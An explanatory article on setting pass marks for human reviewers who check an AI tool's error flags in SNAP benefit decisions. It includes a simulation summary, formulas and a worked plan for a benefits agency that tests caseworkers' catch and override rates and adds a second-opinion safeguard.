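Whether a catch rate of 60% is good enough depends on the consequences of the errors that are missed. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) provides a way to work this out. SNAP is the US programme that helps low-income households buy food. From October 2027, a state must pay at least 5% of the cost of its SNAP benefits if its payment error rate is 6% or more. The rate is the money overpaid or underpaid as a share of all benefits.

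The simulation used records from 48 states and the District of Columbia. Of these 49 jurisdictions, 27 started at or above the 6% threshold. In the simulated process, a caseworker makes a preliminary decision, an AI tool flags possible mistakes in it, and an experienced reviewer checks the flags before the household receives any money. Chohlas-Wood assumed that the AI would flag 80% of the errors visible in the file, that 80% of its flags would be right, and that reviewers would correct 80% of the real errors it flagged.

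In "AI-only" review, people check only the flags. In "combined" review, they check the flags first, starting with the cases a statistical model rates riskiest, and then search the unflagged cases. The table shows how many of the 27 jurisdictions got below 6% as the reviewers' correction rate varied.

| Real flagged errors that reviewers correct | AI-only review | Combined review |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 17 | 24 |
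| 80% | 19 | 26 |
| 100% | 21 | 27 |

If a state needs its reviewers to correct 80% of flagged errors to avoid the penalty, then 80% is its pass mark, and a correction rate of 60% is a failure. Another state might pass comfortably at 60%. For AI-only review, a simplified formula shows why:

remaining error rate = starting rate × (1 − s × d × h)

In this formula, s is the share of misspent money that comes from errors the AI could detect, d is the share of those errors it flags, and h is the share of flagged errors that reviewers correct. Suppose s is 70% and d is 80%. A state that starts at 9% needs an h of about 60% to reach the 6% threshold, because (1 − 6/9) / (0.7 × 0.8) = 0.60, and a state that starts at 12% needs about 89%. A state that starts at 14% would need 102%, so even perfect reviewers could not get it to the threshold. It would have to improve the tool or search for errors in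 other ways.

Under combined review, 25 jurisdictions reached the target when Chohlas-Wood lowered the AI's detection rate to 60%, compared with 24 when the reviewers' correction rate fell to 60%. Someone may still search a case that the AI failed to flag, but nobody searches a case again after a reviewer dismisses its flag. Wrongly dismissing a flag is under-reliance on the AI, so a test of this arrangement should include plenty of correct flags.

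These correction rates are assumptions, not measurements of real reviewers. The results depended even more on which kinds of error the AI could detect. Changing that assumption moved the number of jurisdictions that succeeded with AI-only review from 14 to 27. The public records also understate most states' error rates, which makes the target look easier to reach. The simulation is therefore more useful as a method for setting a pass mark than as a forecast.

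The payment error rate also leaves out some of the harm. In the simulation, the only effect of a false flag is the time spent checking it, but a real reviewer might accept one and make a correct payment wrong. The data covered households that were receiving benefits, so the simulation can't show whether the tool would cause wrongful refusals. An agency that based its pass mark only on the 6% threshold could save money while refusing more eligible people, so it needs a separate limit on wrongful refusals.

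### A worked plan for a benefits agency

Suppose an agency decides 200,000 claims a year and wants a tool that recommends approval or refusal. A senior official takes responsibility for the risk. Because the tool will influence decisions with legal consequences, the agency puts it in tier R4. It completes its privacy and equality assessments, consults the unions and writes the right to test the tool into its contract. It also confirms that caseworkers can override a recommendation without asking a manager.

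An independent team of testers then meets claimants and advisers to list the failures that worry them. The testers run the tool on closed cases that experts have decided again. They find that it is right 95% of the time, which just meets the CDDO's standard for R4. In a year it would produce:

- 117,000 correct recommendations to approve
- 73,000 correct recommendations to refuse
- 7,000 wrong recommendations to refuse
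- 3,000 wrong recommendations to approve

The agency sets its pass mark before it tests any reviewers. From a sample of past decisions, experts estimate that staff without the tool wrongly refuse 6,000 claims a year. The senior official decides that the tool must not increase that number. Wrongful refusals can arise when a caseworker accepts a wrong recommendation to refuse or overrides a correct recommendation to approve, so the limit is:

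7,000 × (1 − h) + 117,000 × f ≤ 6,000

Here h is the share of wrong recommendations to refuse that caseworkers catch, and f is the share of correct recommendations to approve that they override. The h they need rises quickly with f.

| Correct approvals overridden (f) | Catch rate needed (h) |
|---|---|
| 1% | 31% |
| 2% | 48% |
| 3% | 65% |
| 4% | 82% |
| 5% | 98% |

The agency sets a similar limit for wrongful approvals. It also agrees in advance that it will deploy the tool if the number of wrongful refusals stays within the limit even at the pessimistic end of the estimates. If staying within the limit requires an extra safeguard, it will use the tool only in cases with that safeguard. It will withdraw the tool if no safeguard works or if the safeguard takes more staff time than the tool saves.

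Sixty caseworkers then decide 40 closed cases each with the tool, and another 60 decide the same cases without it. The caseworkers with the tool catch 60% of the wrong recommendations to refuse and override 3% of the correct recommendations to approve. That implies 6,310 wrongful refusals a year, slightly over the limit. The margins of error are about 6 percentage points for the catch rate and 1.6 for the override rate. If the true rates were 54% and 4.6%, there would be about 8,600 wrongful refusals a year.

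The agency therefore can't deploy the tool as planned. The unaided group's results help it choose a remedy. If those caseworkers wrongly refused far fewer of the same claims, the tool is causing wrongful refusals, and a second opinion from someone who hasn't seen its output may help. The EDPS calls this the four-eyes principle. Whenever a caseworker proposes a refusal, a second caseworker decides the claim without seeing the tool's recommendation or the first decision. If they disagree, a senior colleague makes the final decision.

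This check has to reverse at least 31% of the wrongful refusals to meet the limit even in the pessimistic case. The testers measure this share by planting new errors. If the check reverses half of the wrongful refusals, about 3,200 remain, or 4,300 in the pessimistic case. The agency can then go ahead on a restricted basis, provided wrongful approvals also stay within their limit.

The agency first introduces the tool in one office. Because caseworkers may catch fewer errors when errors are rare, the testers add invented claims to that office's queue at a realistic rate. They compare the results with the pass mark before other offices receive the tool. If the supplier later changes the model, the CDDO's rules for R4 require the agency to halt the service until it has validated the new version and the senior official has signed it off.

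The last step is to calculate whether the restricted version still saves time. If the tool saves 15 minutes on each of the 200,000 claims, it saves 50,000 hours a year. The agency proposes about 79,000 refusals a year, and a second decision on each takes half an hour, so the safeguard uses about 39,500 of those hours and leaves a saving of about 10,500. If second decisions took more than about 38 minutes each, the safeguard would use more time than the tool saved, and the agency should withdraw the tool.
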